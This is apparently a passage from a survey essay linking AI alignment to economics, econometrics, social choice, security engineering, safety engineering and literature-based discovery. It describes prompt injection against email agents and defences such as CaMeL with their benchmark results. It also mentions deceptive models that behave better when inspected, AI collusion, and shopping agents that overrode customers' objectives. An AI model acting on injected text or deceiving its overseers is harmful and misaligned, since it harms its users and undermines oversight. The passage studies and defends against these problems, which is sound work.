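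Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, objected in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* that the argument assumes institutions can catch and punish agents who abuse their position. In 2020 Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson published a longer assessment, *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* They asked Christiano whether his scenario required unusually high rents. He thought it didn't, because the AI systems could earn ordinary rents and later use them to gain influence or start a conflict. Economic models estimate the rents an agent can extract, but not how it will use them.

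Carlier and Davidson also considered accidents, in which an AI system does something disastrous that its owner never imagined. In most principal-agent models, the principal knows every action open to the agent, so such accidents can't occur. A few models let the principal be unaware of some actions, but their conclusions follow almost directly from what the modeller assumes the principal has overlooked.

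They found other obstacles to applying these models to AI. After an extensive search and conversations with contract theorists, they knew of only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. Most models also assume that courts enforce contracts. Small changes in the assumptions can greatly change the results, so there is no general answer to how large an AI system's rents would be. The multitask example is also sensitive to its assumptions, since changing γ from 0.5 to 0 turns a harmful bonus into a useful one. But it is easier to apply because it identifies what to check, which is whether the measured and unmeasured tasks compete.

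Hanson rejected much of this in the comments. He wrote that critics could accuse any theory of resting on unproven assumptions, and that real employers are unaware of many things too. If this unawareness mattered as much as the audit implied, he argued, economists would have had good reason to model it. He added that supply and demand is a useful model even though its conclusions are easy to derive. The authors replied that the economists they had consulted saw little to learn from models of unawareness, but conceded that others might disagree. After another reader questioned their statement that agents will inevitably earn rents, they corrected it. Their own conclusion was that new models built for AI could be useful where the existing ones are not.

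One commenter pointed out that the audit's main findings are negative, yet it does not describe how the search was done, so nobody can repeat it or see what it might have missed. This problem affects every search for precedents. The findings do have some independent support, since another reader looked for models of limited principals with perfectly rational agents in five review papers that Hanson had cited, and found none.

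Others preferred experiments to argument. According to a comment under Hanson's post, Phelps and Ranson (2023) gave agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a simple online shopping task in which the agents' interests conflicted with the customer's, and both overrode the customer's objectives. The experiment shows that the conflict can arise, but it doesn't measure how large the losses would be with more capable agents, which was the point in dispute.

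### Working out rewards from behaviour

Economics and alignment sometimes use the same equations. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what reward would explain an agent's behaviour. Stuart Russell named the problem in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published algorithms for it in 2000. Econometricians were already using dynamic discrete choice models to estimate people's aims from sequences of decisions.

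The classic example is John Rust's 1987 study of Harold Zurcher, who was in charge of maintenance for the buses of Madison, Wisconsin. Each month Zurcher decided whether to replace a bus's engine or keep it running. Replacement was expensive, but an old engine cost more to maintain and might break down with passengers on board. Rust used ten years of records for 104 buses to estimate the costs that would make Zurcher's decisions sensible. He assumed that Zurcher also knew things that the records did not show, and treated these as random. With a standard choice of distribution, the probability of taking action *a* when the bus is in state *x* is

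*P*(*a* | *x*) = exp(*v*(*x*, *a*)) / Σ exp(*v*(*x*, *a*′))

where *v* is the value of an action, including its expected consequences, and the sum covers all the available actions. If keeping an engine is worth 2 units more than replacing it, the probability of replacement is 1 / (1 + e²), or about 12%.

In 2008 and 2010, Brian Ziebart and colleagues derived closely related models from a different starting point, the principle of maximum entropy, which favours the explanation that assumes the least beyond the data. Among other things, they used their approach to predict taxi drivers' routes. For uncertain environments, it leads to the same formula for choosing actions.

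Russell's 1998 paper mentions the econometric work, including Thomas Sargent's 1978 study of how firms hire workers and the rapid growth of the field that followed. AI researchers and econometricians nevertheless developed their methods largely separately. In 2020 the economist Mitsuru Igami showed that the learning method of Bonanza, a program that plays the Japanese board game shogi, closely resembled Rust's method, and that part of AlphaGo corresponded to a later econometric shortcut.

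Econometricians had also shown that behaviour alone does not reveal a person's rewards. If Zurcher keeps an old engine, he may think that new ones are too expensive or he may care little about future breakdowns. In 2002 Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved that choices determine the rewards only after the analyst has fixed several other things, including the reward for one reference action and how much the person values the future. Ng and Russell had noticed a simpler form of the problem, that a reward of zero everywhere is compatible with any behaviour. This matters for alignment because two rewards that explain the same past behaviour can make different actions optimal when conditions change.

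Recent work treats the two literatures as one. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025) present dynamic discrete choice and a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning as the same estimation problem, and their method can handle complex rewards without first modelling how the environment changes. At the end of 2025, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus combined flexible machine learning models with econometricians' concern for valid confidence intervals. Someone starting in this area in 2026 could find Rust's work by following references, which would have been much harder in 2008.

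### Combining people's preferences

Developers often train language models by showing people two answers and asking which is better. They then fit a reward model that gives higher scores to the preferred answers, and train the language model to earn high scores. The usual formula for the probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B is

exp(*r*_A) / (exp(*r*_A) + exp(*r*_B))

where *r* is an answer's score. This is Rust's formula with two options and no future. Christiano and colleagues used it in their 2017 paper on learning from human preferences and credited the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who had published it in 1952. They knew the statistical precedent, but their method did not draw on social choice theory, which studies how to turn the preferences of many people into one decision.

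When the people comparing answers disagree, fitting a single reward to their comparisons works as a voting rule, so social choice theory applies. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield had already described combining several people's preferences as alignment at its most general, and linked it to Kenneth Arrow's 1951 work. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed that, under standard conditions, the fitted reward ranks answers by their Borda count. In this scoring method from eighteenth-century France, an option gets one point from each voter for every rival that voter ranks below it.

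Suppose three people rank three answers A, B, C and two people rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to both B and C. But if everyone compares every pair, A wins 6 comparisons, B wins 7 and C wins 2, so B gets the highest reward. Without C, only the comparison between A and B remains, and A wins it three to two. Adding C, a version of B that everyone considers slightly worse, is therefore enough to move B ahead of A.

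Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, tested the standard Bradley–Terry method against social choice theory's basic requirements, or axioms. They studied rewards that are weighted sums of an answer's features. With such rewards, Bradley–Terry and a broad family of similar methods can fail to follow the majority even when some permitted reward would match every majority preference. These methods can also rank one answer above another even when everyone prefers the other. This second failure does not occur in a plain Borda count. It arises because a weighted sum cannot score each answer independently, so improving the fit elsewhere can reverse a unanimous preference. The paper also constructs a rule that satisfies both requirements. Several of its authors specialise in social choice, which explains why they knew which tests to apply.

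In 2025 Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang showed that near-duplicate answers can distort the standard reward, as C did in the example, and proposed giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang compared the average satisfaction a trained model provides with the highest achievable average. In the worst cases, the standard method falls short by a very large factor, depending on which pairs of answers people compare. A method that looks for a policy that no other policy can beat in a majority of comparisons has a much better worst-case guarantee.

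Most of these results show what can go wrong, but not how often it does. Xiao and colleagues (2025) asked why the standard method works well in practice if it breaks so many axioms. They proved that it follows the majority under assumptions about people's preferences that they consider realistic. In the example above, the problem came from two groups with opposed views of A, so a developer could start by checking whether the people comparing answers are divided in that way.

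## Security and safety engineering: deputies, adversaries and shared failures

The economic models in the previous section concern conflicts of interest between an agent and its employer. Security engineers also worry about outsiders who turn an honest agent against its employer, and safety engineers study accidents in which nobody meant any harm. Both groups analysed problems that AI researchers later met in neural networks and language models. The older analysis has led to defences against prompt injection, and researchers have measured how well these defences work and what their drawbacks are.

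### The confused deputy

In the late 1970s, a user of Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers, wiped out the company's billing records by running a compiler. Norm Hardy tells the story in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), with a few inessential details changed.

The compiler was in a directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept a file in SYSX of statistics about which language features people used, so the staff gave it a licence to write to any file in that directory. The billing file was in SYSX too. When a user named the billing file as the place for debugging output, the operating system let the compiler write over the bills because it had the licence.

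Hardy finds a flaw in each obvious remedy. The compiler could refuse to write in other people's directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse to put debugging output in SYSX, but some users might have legitimate access to it, and the directory's name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code. It could check for the billing file's name and refuse to write to it, but that was not the only sensitive file. The code had been correct until the staff added the licence.

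Hardy traced the problem to the compiler being a deputy with authority from two sources. It used the user's authority to write debugging output and its own licence to write statistics, but it could not specify to the operating system which one applied. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and the command covered only authority over files. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

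Hardy's solution is the capability, a token that both identifies a file and gives permission to use it. The compiler holds one capability for the statistics file. A user who wants debugging output gives it another, for a file the user may write to. A user with no right to change the bills has no capability for them to give the compiler, so the compiler needs no rule to protect them. Hardy had feared that the tokens would take up most of the storage, but systems built this way were usually smaller than equivalent ones because they needed fewer special-purpose mechanisms.

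An AI agent that handles email is a deputy of the same kind. Its owner lets it read the mailbox, open files and send messages. It also reads text from strangers, and it may carry out any of that text that looks like an instruction, using the owner's authority. This attack is called prompt injection. The agent corresponds to the compiler, the owner's permissions to the licence, and the stranger's text to the file name. In both cases the outsider could not do the damage directly, and the deputy does not connect each request with the authority of the person behind it.

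The compiler never treated the file name as a command, but the agent does treat the stranger's text as one, and the mapping leaves out this important difference. The same fault occurs in SQL injection, a nearly thirty-year-old attack in which an application mixes a visitor's input with its own database commands and the database executes the result. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance and leave marked places for data. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison recalls that he coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022 because he saw the same fault in both kinds of attack.

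David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that comparing the two attacks is misleading. Parameterised queries work because a database engine treats commands and data differently. A language model has no such distinction to enforce, because it only predicts the next token, or piece of text, from everything that came before. David C doubts that anyone will ever eliminate prompt injection the way programmers can eliminate SQL injection, and recommends thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy".

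The choice of precedent affects what a developer does next. A developer thinking of SQL injection will look for a way to clean or mark the incoming text, whereas one thinking of Hardy's compiler will ask what the agent can do while it reads that text. David C recommends that a model processing text from some party have no more privileges than that party has, which fits Hardy's analysis.

Researchers use Hardy's term differently. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) reserves "confused deputy" for cases in which an authorised user gets the agent to exceed that user's rights. Its example is an employee who has no access to the personnel database and asks the agent for everyone's salary. This is closer to the Tymshare case than prompt injection is, since the agent has not mistaken data for a command. Hardy's article is now easy to find through the AI literature because *Capability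 Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) and *AGENTCAP* (2026), both about controlling what agents may do, cite it.

### Defences and their cost

In 2023 Willison proposed splitting an agent into two language models. A privileged model plans and uses tools but never sees outside text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. The weak point is the information the quarantined model returns. If the user wants to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes, malicious text in the notes could cause the quarantined model to return a different address.

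Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich designed CaMeL (2025), short for "capabilities for machine learning", to close this gap. Suppose the user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder. The privileged model writes a short program that fetches the email, has the quarantined model extract an address, and sends the reminder there. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its sources and the people who may read it, so the address inherits the email's label. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a policy, such as "send only to trusted recipients". If it does not recognise the address, it prompts the user.

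Hardy uses "capability" to mean a permission that a program holds, whereas CaMeL uses it to mean a label on data. The labels come from information-flow control, a branch of computer security that tracks where data can travel, and *CaMeLoT* (2026) traces this part of the design to papers from 1977 onwards. In both CaMeL and Hardy's solution, permission depends on where a request came from, not on whether it looks suspicious. AI researchers also use "capabilities" for whatever a model can do, so the word would make a poor search term.

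Most tests of these defences use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 everyday tasks in simulated office, banking, chat and travel settings. The attacks are in the material the agent reads. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all of them while performing comparably on the tasks. Later tests confirm the protection but find a larger loss in task performance. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL. It also reports that CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw.

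Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that CaMeL's policies account for much of its loss in task completion. With its policy checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack on banking tasks but succeeded in only 18 of 48 attempts at the tasks, about half as many as with the checks off. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that CaMeL also uses more computation, with 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median task. Both task-completion figures come from researchers with systems of their own to promote, but they are consistent with each other.

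One response is to hide less from the planner. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that plans one step at a time. It hides a tool's result only when seeing it would restrict what the planner could do next. The planner can query a quarantined model about the hidden text, but the answer comes in a fixed format that leaves little room for an instruction. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. With the policy checks off, the extra machinery reduced task performance by 6.3%.

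To get a guarantee as well as good test results, Garby and colleagues built a small programming language for agents. They used the proof checker Lean to prove that secret or untrusted data cannot influence anything labelled public or trusted unless the program explicitly allows it, although whether the program finishes may still reveal something. Their agent did about twice as well on the banking tasks as CaMeL did with its checks on, and only 2 of 1,296 attacked runs went wrong. In both, the user had told the agent to pay whatever a document specified, and the attacker had altered the document. Labels cannot help much in such cases, because the user has asked the agent to rely on an untrusted source.

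They also found a gap in CaMeL's tracking. CaMeL updates labels based on the lines of a program that run, but the fact that a line did not run can also reveal a secret. J. S. Fenton described this problem in 1974, Dorothy Denning restated it in 1976, and other researchers rediscovered it decades later. CaMeL's designers had borrowed from the right field but had not adopted all of its results.

Protecting each agent separately is not enough when agents work together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows that text one protected agent handles as data can reach the next as an instruction. The paper's remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and an interpreter keeps anything from a tool out of the instruction channel. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and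 0.0% with multi-CaMeL.

Two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, account for nearly all the successful attacks on unprotected agents. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that this may reflect the benchmark's fixed attacks, and that attackers who adapt to a model do better. Stronger models also lose less performance when protected. On a separate set of professional tasks, individual CaMeL lowered the task success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average and 0.85 for the strongest two.

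Agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen are harder to protect, because they normally choose each click after seeing the result of the last. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write the whole plan in advance, with branches for whatever the screen might show. Agents using this method retained up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. An outsider cannot add an action to such a plan, but a misleading screen can still affect which branch the agent follows.

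The precedent has therefore led to strong protection, with drawbacks that depend on the policies and the model. People still have to write the policies, and Willison worries that users who have to approve one action after another will end up approving everything.

### Spam filters and adversarial examples

Developers can also train a filter to recognise malicious text. Willison is sceptical, because if a filter catches 99% of attacks, an attacker can look for the other 1%. Spammers have been looking for ways past filters for more than twenty years, and research on their methods is a precedent for a famous discovery about neural networks.

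Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli, who took part in the early research, recount the history of the field in *Wild Patterns* (2018). In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues modelled spam filtering as a game in which the sender can alter messages at some penalty and the filter is designed to anticipate the sender's best move. In 2005 Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek measured how many innocent words a sender would have to add to a blocked message to get it through. Adding 150 words or fewer was enough for half of the blocked messages, and about 30 were enough if the sender could test messages on the filter first. The filters they tested added up a score for each word, so enough harmless words could outweigh the suspicious ones.

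In December 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues published *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They changed images so slightly that a person would see no difference, yet a leading image classifier mislabeled them. They called these images adversarial examples. Networks with a different design or different training data also mislabeled many of them.

Three months earlier, Biggio and colleagues had presented a closely related method at a machine-learning conference. Both groups used the classifier's gradient, which measures how its output responds to small changes in each part of the input. Biggio's group applied it to handwritten digits and malicious PDF files, testing small neural networks and other classifiers. Biggio and Roli describe the Google result as an independent discovery.

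A year later Ian Goodfellow and colleagues offered an explanation that makes the link with spam filters clearer. Suppose a classifier computes a score by multiplying each input value *x*ᵢ by a weight *w*ᵢ and adding the results. If every value changes by a small amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, the score changes by

ε × (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|)

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of these values, and the weights have an average size of 0.01. Changing every value by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score then raises it by about 15, although each value contributes only a tiny part of that. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave enough like such a sum for small changes to add up in the same way. The small effects of harmless words also add up this way in a spam filter.

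The older work already modelled an adversary who looks for an easy change that crosses the classifier's boundary, and a defender who has to expect this. Spammers' changes could be visible, as long as the messages stayed readable. The 2013 result showed that even the most accurate image classifiers of the time would fail on changes that people cannot see. It also interested people who were not worried about attackers, because it suggested that networks recognise images very differently from humans.

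Biggio and Roli, who had their own claim to priority, argue that later researchers lost something by starting afresh. Many of them tested a classifier by finding the smallest change that would fool it. A real attacker will use the most effective change available, even if it is larger, so these tests can make a classifier look safer than it is. The lesson still applies to AI agents. Foerster and colleagues note that defences for computer-use agents mostly rely on recognising patterns and are known to be fragile.

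### When safety layers fail together

Developers who do not trust any single defence can combine several. If three layers each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Nuclear engineers learned to distrust this multiplication, because one fire or design error can disable several safeguards at once. They call this a common-cause failure. A simple model from the 1970s assumes that a fraction β of each layer's failures comes from a cause that disables every layer. If each of *n* layers fails with probability *p*, the chance that all of them fail is about

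β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.1, β = 0.1 and three layers, this gives 0.01 + 0.09³ = 0.0107, or about 1.1%. That is more than ten times the figure for independent layers.

| Number of layers | Failures independent | A tenth from one common cause | All from one common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.0% | 10% |

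Adding seven more layers to the first three hardly helps, since the common cause alone accounts for 1%.

Programs written by separate people can fail on the same inputs, though software engineers once hoped they would fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested for independence in 1986 by giving one specification to programmers at two universities and running the resulting 27 programs on a million test cases. Several programs failed on the same case much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because people working alone had made similar mistakes on the difficult parts of the problem.

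Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the idea to alignment. They take the two extremes in the table's last row, ten independent techniques and ten perfectly correlated ones, and ask which end real techniques are closer to. They list seven conditions that might defeat a technique:

- developers are unwilling to bear its cost;
- AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps;
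- models become deceptive early in training;
- AI systems collude;
- training on something narrow, such as insecure code, causes misbehaviour in general;
- judging a task is about as hard as doing it;
- models generalise from alignment training in dangerous ways.

They then judge whether each condition would affect each of seven techniques. The table gives the totals.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that affect it | Unclear |
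|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People's judgements train a reward model | 5 | 0 |
| AI feedback | An AI judges answers by written principles | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 | 0 |
| Debate | Two systems argue before a human judge | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Developers alter internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty | 2 | 0 |
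| Iterated amplification | A person divides tasks among weaker AIs, and their joint work trains a stronger one | 2 | 0 |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | 1 | 2 |

All five conditions that affect human feedback also affect AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation, so a developer who combined these three techniques would have much less protection than three independent techniques would provide. These three are the cheap techniques that fit easily into current training. Iterated amplification and Scientist AI share fewer weaknesses with the others, but cost too much for most companies to adopt.

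Dung and Mai recommend research on combining debate with representation engineering. At least one of the two techniques withstands every condition except dangerous generalisation, though Dung and Mai are unsure whether developers would pay for debate. In five of the seven conditions, however, only one would still work, so the combination covers more conditions than either technique alone but provides little backup.

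These judgements come from two researchers, who call their analysis exploratory and do not estimate how likely any condition is. Some are also inconsistent. In the text, iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but the paper's table lists it as resistant to both. Counting those two would raise the technique's total from 2 to 4. The larger obstacle is that nobody has records of alignment techniques failing in highly capable systems, whereas nuclear engineers can estimate β from records of past equipment failures.

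### People as the last safeguard

Many developers add a person as the final layer, to approve an agent's actions or step in when something goes wrong. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this often works badly. Her article *Ironies of Automation* was mainly about industrial plants, where operators were increasingly supervising automatic controls.

Bainbridge wrote that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. The operator usually has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Someone who rarely runs the plant by hand loses the skill, yet an emergency requires more skill than usual because something unusual has happened. The operator also needs to know the plant's current state, which takes time to absorb. Experiments had shown that even motivated people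 cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can alert the operator to a problem, but someone then has to notice if the alarm stops working.

She also anticipated a central problem in AI oversight. If designers use a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, faster and with more information, the operator cannot check those decisions in real time and can at best tell whether they seem acceptable. Dung and Mai raise the same problem with human feedback, since people cannot reliably reward true statements about things they cannot assess. AI safety via debate, described earlier, was an attempt to get around this problem.

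Bainbridge's remedies include practice on simulators, a period of manual control in every shift, and automatic systems that fail obviously instead of compensating for a fault until it is too late. She added that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. People who review the work of AI agents could adopt some of these remedies, for instance by doing part of the work themselves and taking regular tests with planted errors. But Bainbridge's operators were losing a skill they had once had, while a person supervising a system that is better than any human at its task never had the skill.

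In 2018, an Uber test car failed to recognise a woman with a bicycle and killed her. The safety driver, whose job was to take over in such a case, also failed to react, and prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) discusses the crash and borrows Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when a larger system fails. A user who approves hundreds of an agent's actions a day could end up in the same position.

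### The criticism from system safety

Kroll and colleagues work in the tradition of system safety, which treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its people and organisations. Leveson, who had tested the 27 programs with Knight, became its best-known theorist. In her approach, analysts first name the losses to prevent and the system states, called hazards, that could lead to them. They then map who or what controls each part of the system, and with what information. For each control action, they ask when taking, omitting or mistiming it would be dangerous, and work out how that might happen.

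This differs from looking for faulty parts, because accidents can happen when every part works as specified. The Tymshare compiler is a small example, as are Peters-Gill and colleagues' agents, which were each secure until they began to exchange messages. Kroll and colleagues give larger examples, including the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing told regulators that one of the plane's subsystems had worked well in a military tanker, but the 737 MAX version differed in important ways that the company did not explain to pilots, and fatal crashes followed.

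In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) criticizes the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the work of 96 experts, for focusing mostly on how reliably a model avoids unsafe outputs. Dobbe argues that reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. An accurate face-recognition system can help its owner persecute a minority. A weather model can make mistakes without endangering an aircraft, because crews receive new measurements and train for sudden changes. Dobbe concludes that nobody can call a model safe without saying where and how people will use it.

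The criticism also applies to calculations of the risk that layered safeguards will fail. Kroll and colleagues object to estimates that multiply small probabilities of component failure, and to the "Swiss cheese" model that Dung and Mai adopt, in which an accident happens when holes in several layers line up. Allowing for common causes answers part of the objection, but the formula still leaves out accidents in which every layer works as specified. Dung and Mai deliberately set organisational questions aside, so their results do not conflict with this point.

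Defenders of a separate field of AI safety can reply that accident methods assume a known design and intent. An analyst can list the unsafe actions of a valve because an engineer decided what the valve was for. Nobody designed the inner workings of a neural network in this way, and training may have given a model aims that its developers did not choose. As Dobbe acknowledges, the *International AI Safety Report* gives related reasons why general-purpose AI is harder to manage: its uses are unusually broad, developers do not understand how their models work, and the systems increasingly act on their own. A deceptive model adds a further problem because, unlike a valve, it can behave better when it is being inspected.

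Dobbe accepts much of this and draws the opposite conclusion. Leveson had described a "curse of flexibility" in software. Because software has few physical limits, developers keep adding to it until they reach the limit of what people can understand. For Dobbe, a model that nobody understands is a reason to consider simpler systems for safety-critical work rather than look for a different theory of safety.

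Kroll and colleagues reject the idea that AI is too novel for established methods, and point out that ordinary software often behaves surprisingly too. But most of their cases, such as Chernobyl and the *Challenger* space shuttle, involve machines with a definite purpose, and their analysis excludes hypothetical future AI. Such cases cannot show that the methods would work on a model that conceals its aims.

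Considering the model separately from the organisation around it resolves part of the dispute. An analyst can ask who is able to halt a training run, what that person would know at the time and who would want the run to continue, without understanding the network. Leveson's method suits those questions but is less useful for predicting what the model will do. Security engineers have a cruder approach that does not depend on knowing the model's intentions. David C advises designers to assume that an attacker could do anything the model's tools allow, and to restrict the tools accordingly.

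## Linking literatures that do not cite each other

Most of the connections described in the last two sections came from people who already knew both fields. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, argued that a library search could turn up connections that nobody knew. Some conclusions follow from combining published papers, but nobody draws them because the people who read one set of papers do not read the other. Swanson called this "undiscovered public knowledge". His work led to a field called literature-based discovery, where researchers have spent forty years on a problem similar to the search for precedents.

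Swanson's ABC method joins two literatures through a term they share. If one literature connects A with B, another connects B with C, and no paper connects A with C, then a link between A and C is a hypothesis worth testing. Swanson looked for literatures that were "complementary but disjoint". *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* explains that truly disjoint literatures have no articles in common.

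### Fish oil and magnesium

His first case was Raynaud's syndrome, in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes narrow too much, usually in the cold. *EpiphaNet* recounts that Swanson found a few reports that patients had unusually viscous blood and stiff red blood cells. He then searched for titles about such blood factors that did not mention Raynaud's, and learned that fish oil in the diet made blood less viscous and red cells more flexible. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* adds another middle term, platelet aggregation, the clumping of the cell fragments that help blood clot. Raynaud's patients had too much of it. *Platelet-membrane fatty acids, platelet aggregation, and thromboxane formation during a mackerel diet* (1980) had already reported that platelets clumped less in seven healthy men who had eaten mackerel for a week.

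Swanson proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. Three years later DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah published a double-blind trial, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*, in which 32 patients took twelve capsules of either fish oil or olive oil a day. Some had primary Raynaud's, which has no underlying disease. At the start, the researchers could trigger an attack in 20 of these patients. Six or twelve weeks later, they could no longer trigger one in 5 of the 11 on fish oil, compared with 1 of the 9 on olive oil. Fish oil did not help patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease.

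The trial was small, and few researchers followed it up. Wren (2004), in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, found only five papers on the link. Three were about text mining, one was the trial, and the fifth reported no significant effect in patients with a disease whose symptoms include Raynaud's.

In 1988 Swanson published eleven indirect connections between migraine and magnesium deficiency, one of which involved seizures. Doctors have since used magnesium to prevent migraine and to treat attacks, as *Role of magnesium in the pathogenesis and treatment of migraine* (2009) describes. In NY Headache's *Magnesium and migraines* (2015), a doctor who had studied the treatment reports that infusions brought dramatic relief to patients who were short of magnesium during an attack. Trials of oral magnesium had weaker results, which the doctor attributes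 to poor absorption. The doctor recommends magnesium to everyone with migraine, so the article is not a neutral summary.

The magnesium link had some precedent. In *Literature-based Resurrection of Neglected Medical Discoveries* (2011), Swanson describes a 1973 German article by a doctor named Vosgerau, who had injected ten migraine patients with magnesium glutamate and reported that their attacks soon stopped. Other authors cited the article only twice in fifteen years. In 1987, it was still the only article in Medline, the main database of medical papers, with both "migraine" and "magnesium" in its title. Swanson discussed this article and two others from 1985 in his 1988 paper. Over the next ten years, the three received about 57 citations, all but two of them from papers that also cited Swanson.

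Vosgerau's article is therefore much like a precedent. It was in print and contained a usable result, but the people who needed it did not know about it. Swanson guessed that the article had attracted little interest because nobody in 1973 could explain how magnesium would affect migraine. His eleven connections offered possible explanations.

### The closed and open forms

The closed form of the method starts with both A and C and looks for terms that connect them. Swanson and his colleague Neil Smalheiser wrote a program for this called Arrowsmith. The steps are:

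1. Search for papers on A and, separately, for papers on C.
2. List the words and phrases that occur in the titles of both sets.
3. Remove terms that are too general and rank the rest.
4. For each remaining term B, read the A papers and the C papers side by side and judge whether their findings fit together.

The open form starts from A alone:

1. Collect the papers on A and list the terms that often occur in them.
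2. Filter and rank these terms, and keep the best as B terms.
3. Search again from each B term and list the terms that occur with it.
4. Delete any that already occur with A. The rest are the C terms.
5. Rank the C terms by how many B terms lead to them, or how strongly, and read the papers behind the best ones.

The open form quickly produces too many candidates. If A occurs with 20 middle terms and each occurs with 100 others, there are 2,000 chains. Extending each chain to 100 more terms gives 200,000. Real searches are worse because some terms are very common. "Blood", for example, was in 17.5% of the 12.9 million records that Wren analysed. A single middle term like this connects A to much of medicine. One search for links between 35 compounds from a plant and three types of diabetes found 2,740,314 paths.

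A good ranking has to favour specific terms over common ones. Wren used a form of mutual information, which compares how often two terms occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

*m*(A, B) = *P*(A and B) / (*P*(A) × *P*(B))

Suppose a library holds a million papers, of which 1,000 mention Raynaud's and 2,000 mention blood viscosity. By chance, the two terms would appear together in two papers. If they appear together in 20, the score is 10. The word "blood" appears in 17.5% of papers, so by chance it would appear in 175 of the Raynaud's papers. Even if it appeared in 350 of them, the score would be only 2.

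To score a link between A and C, Wren took the weaker half of each chain and averaged over all *t* middle terms:

score(A, C) = (1/*t*) × Σ min(*m*(A, B), *m*(B, C))

The new score produced more specific results. When Wren just counted the middle terms, the top results for migraine and Raynaud's included words such as "females" and "development". With the new score, the migraine list had nausea and a migraine drug near the top. But neither ranking would have led a reader quickly to Swanson's discoveries. Fish oil ranked 1,025th by counting and 1,512th with the new score, while magnesium ranked 166th and 458th. Wren points out that Swanson had not used the open form in these cases.

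Other systems have done far better on the same test. *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* used a trained classifier to select links and filtered concepts by semantic type (broad categories such as drugs or symptoms). The table shows magnesium's rank under two scoring rules in a search of papers published before 1988.

| Links kept | Middle terms | Magnesium's rank, first rule | Magnesium's rank, second rule |
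|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,898 | 2 | 4 |
| Accepted by the classifier | 529 | 1 | 2 |
| Suitable semantic type | 236 | 2 | 5 |
| Both filters | 61 | 1 | 1 |

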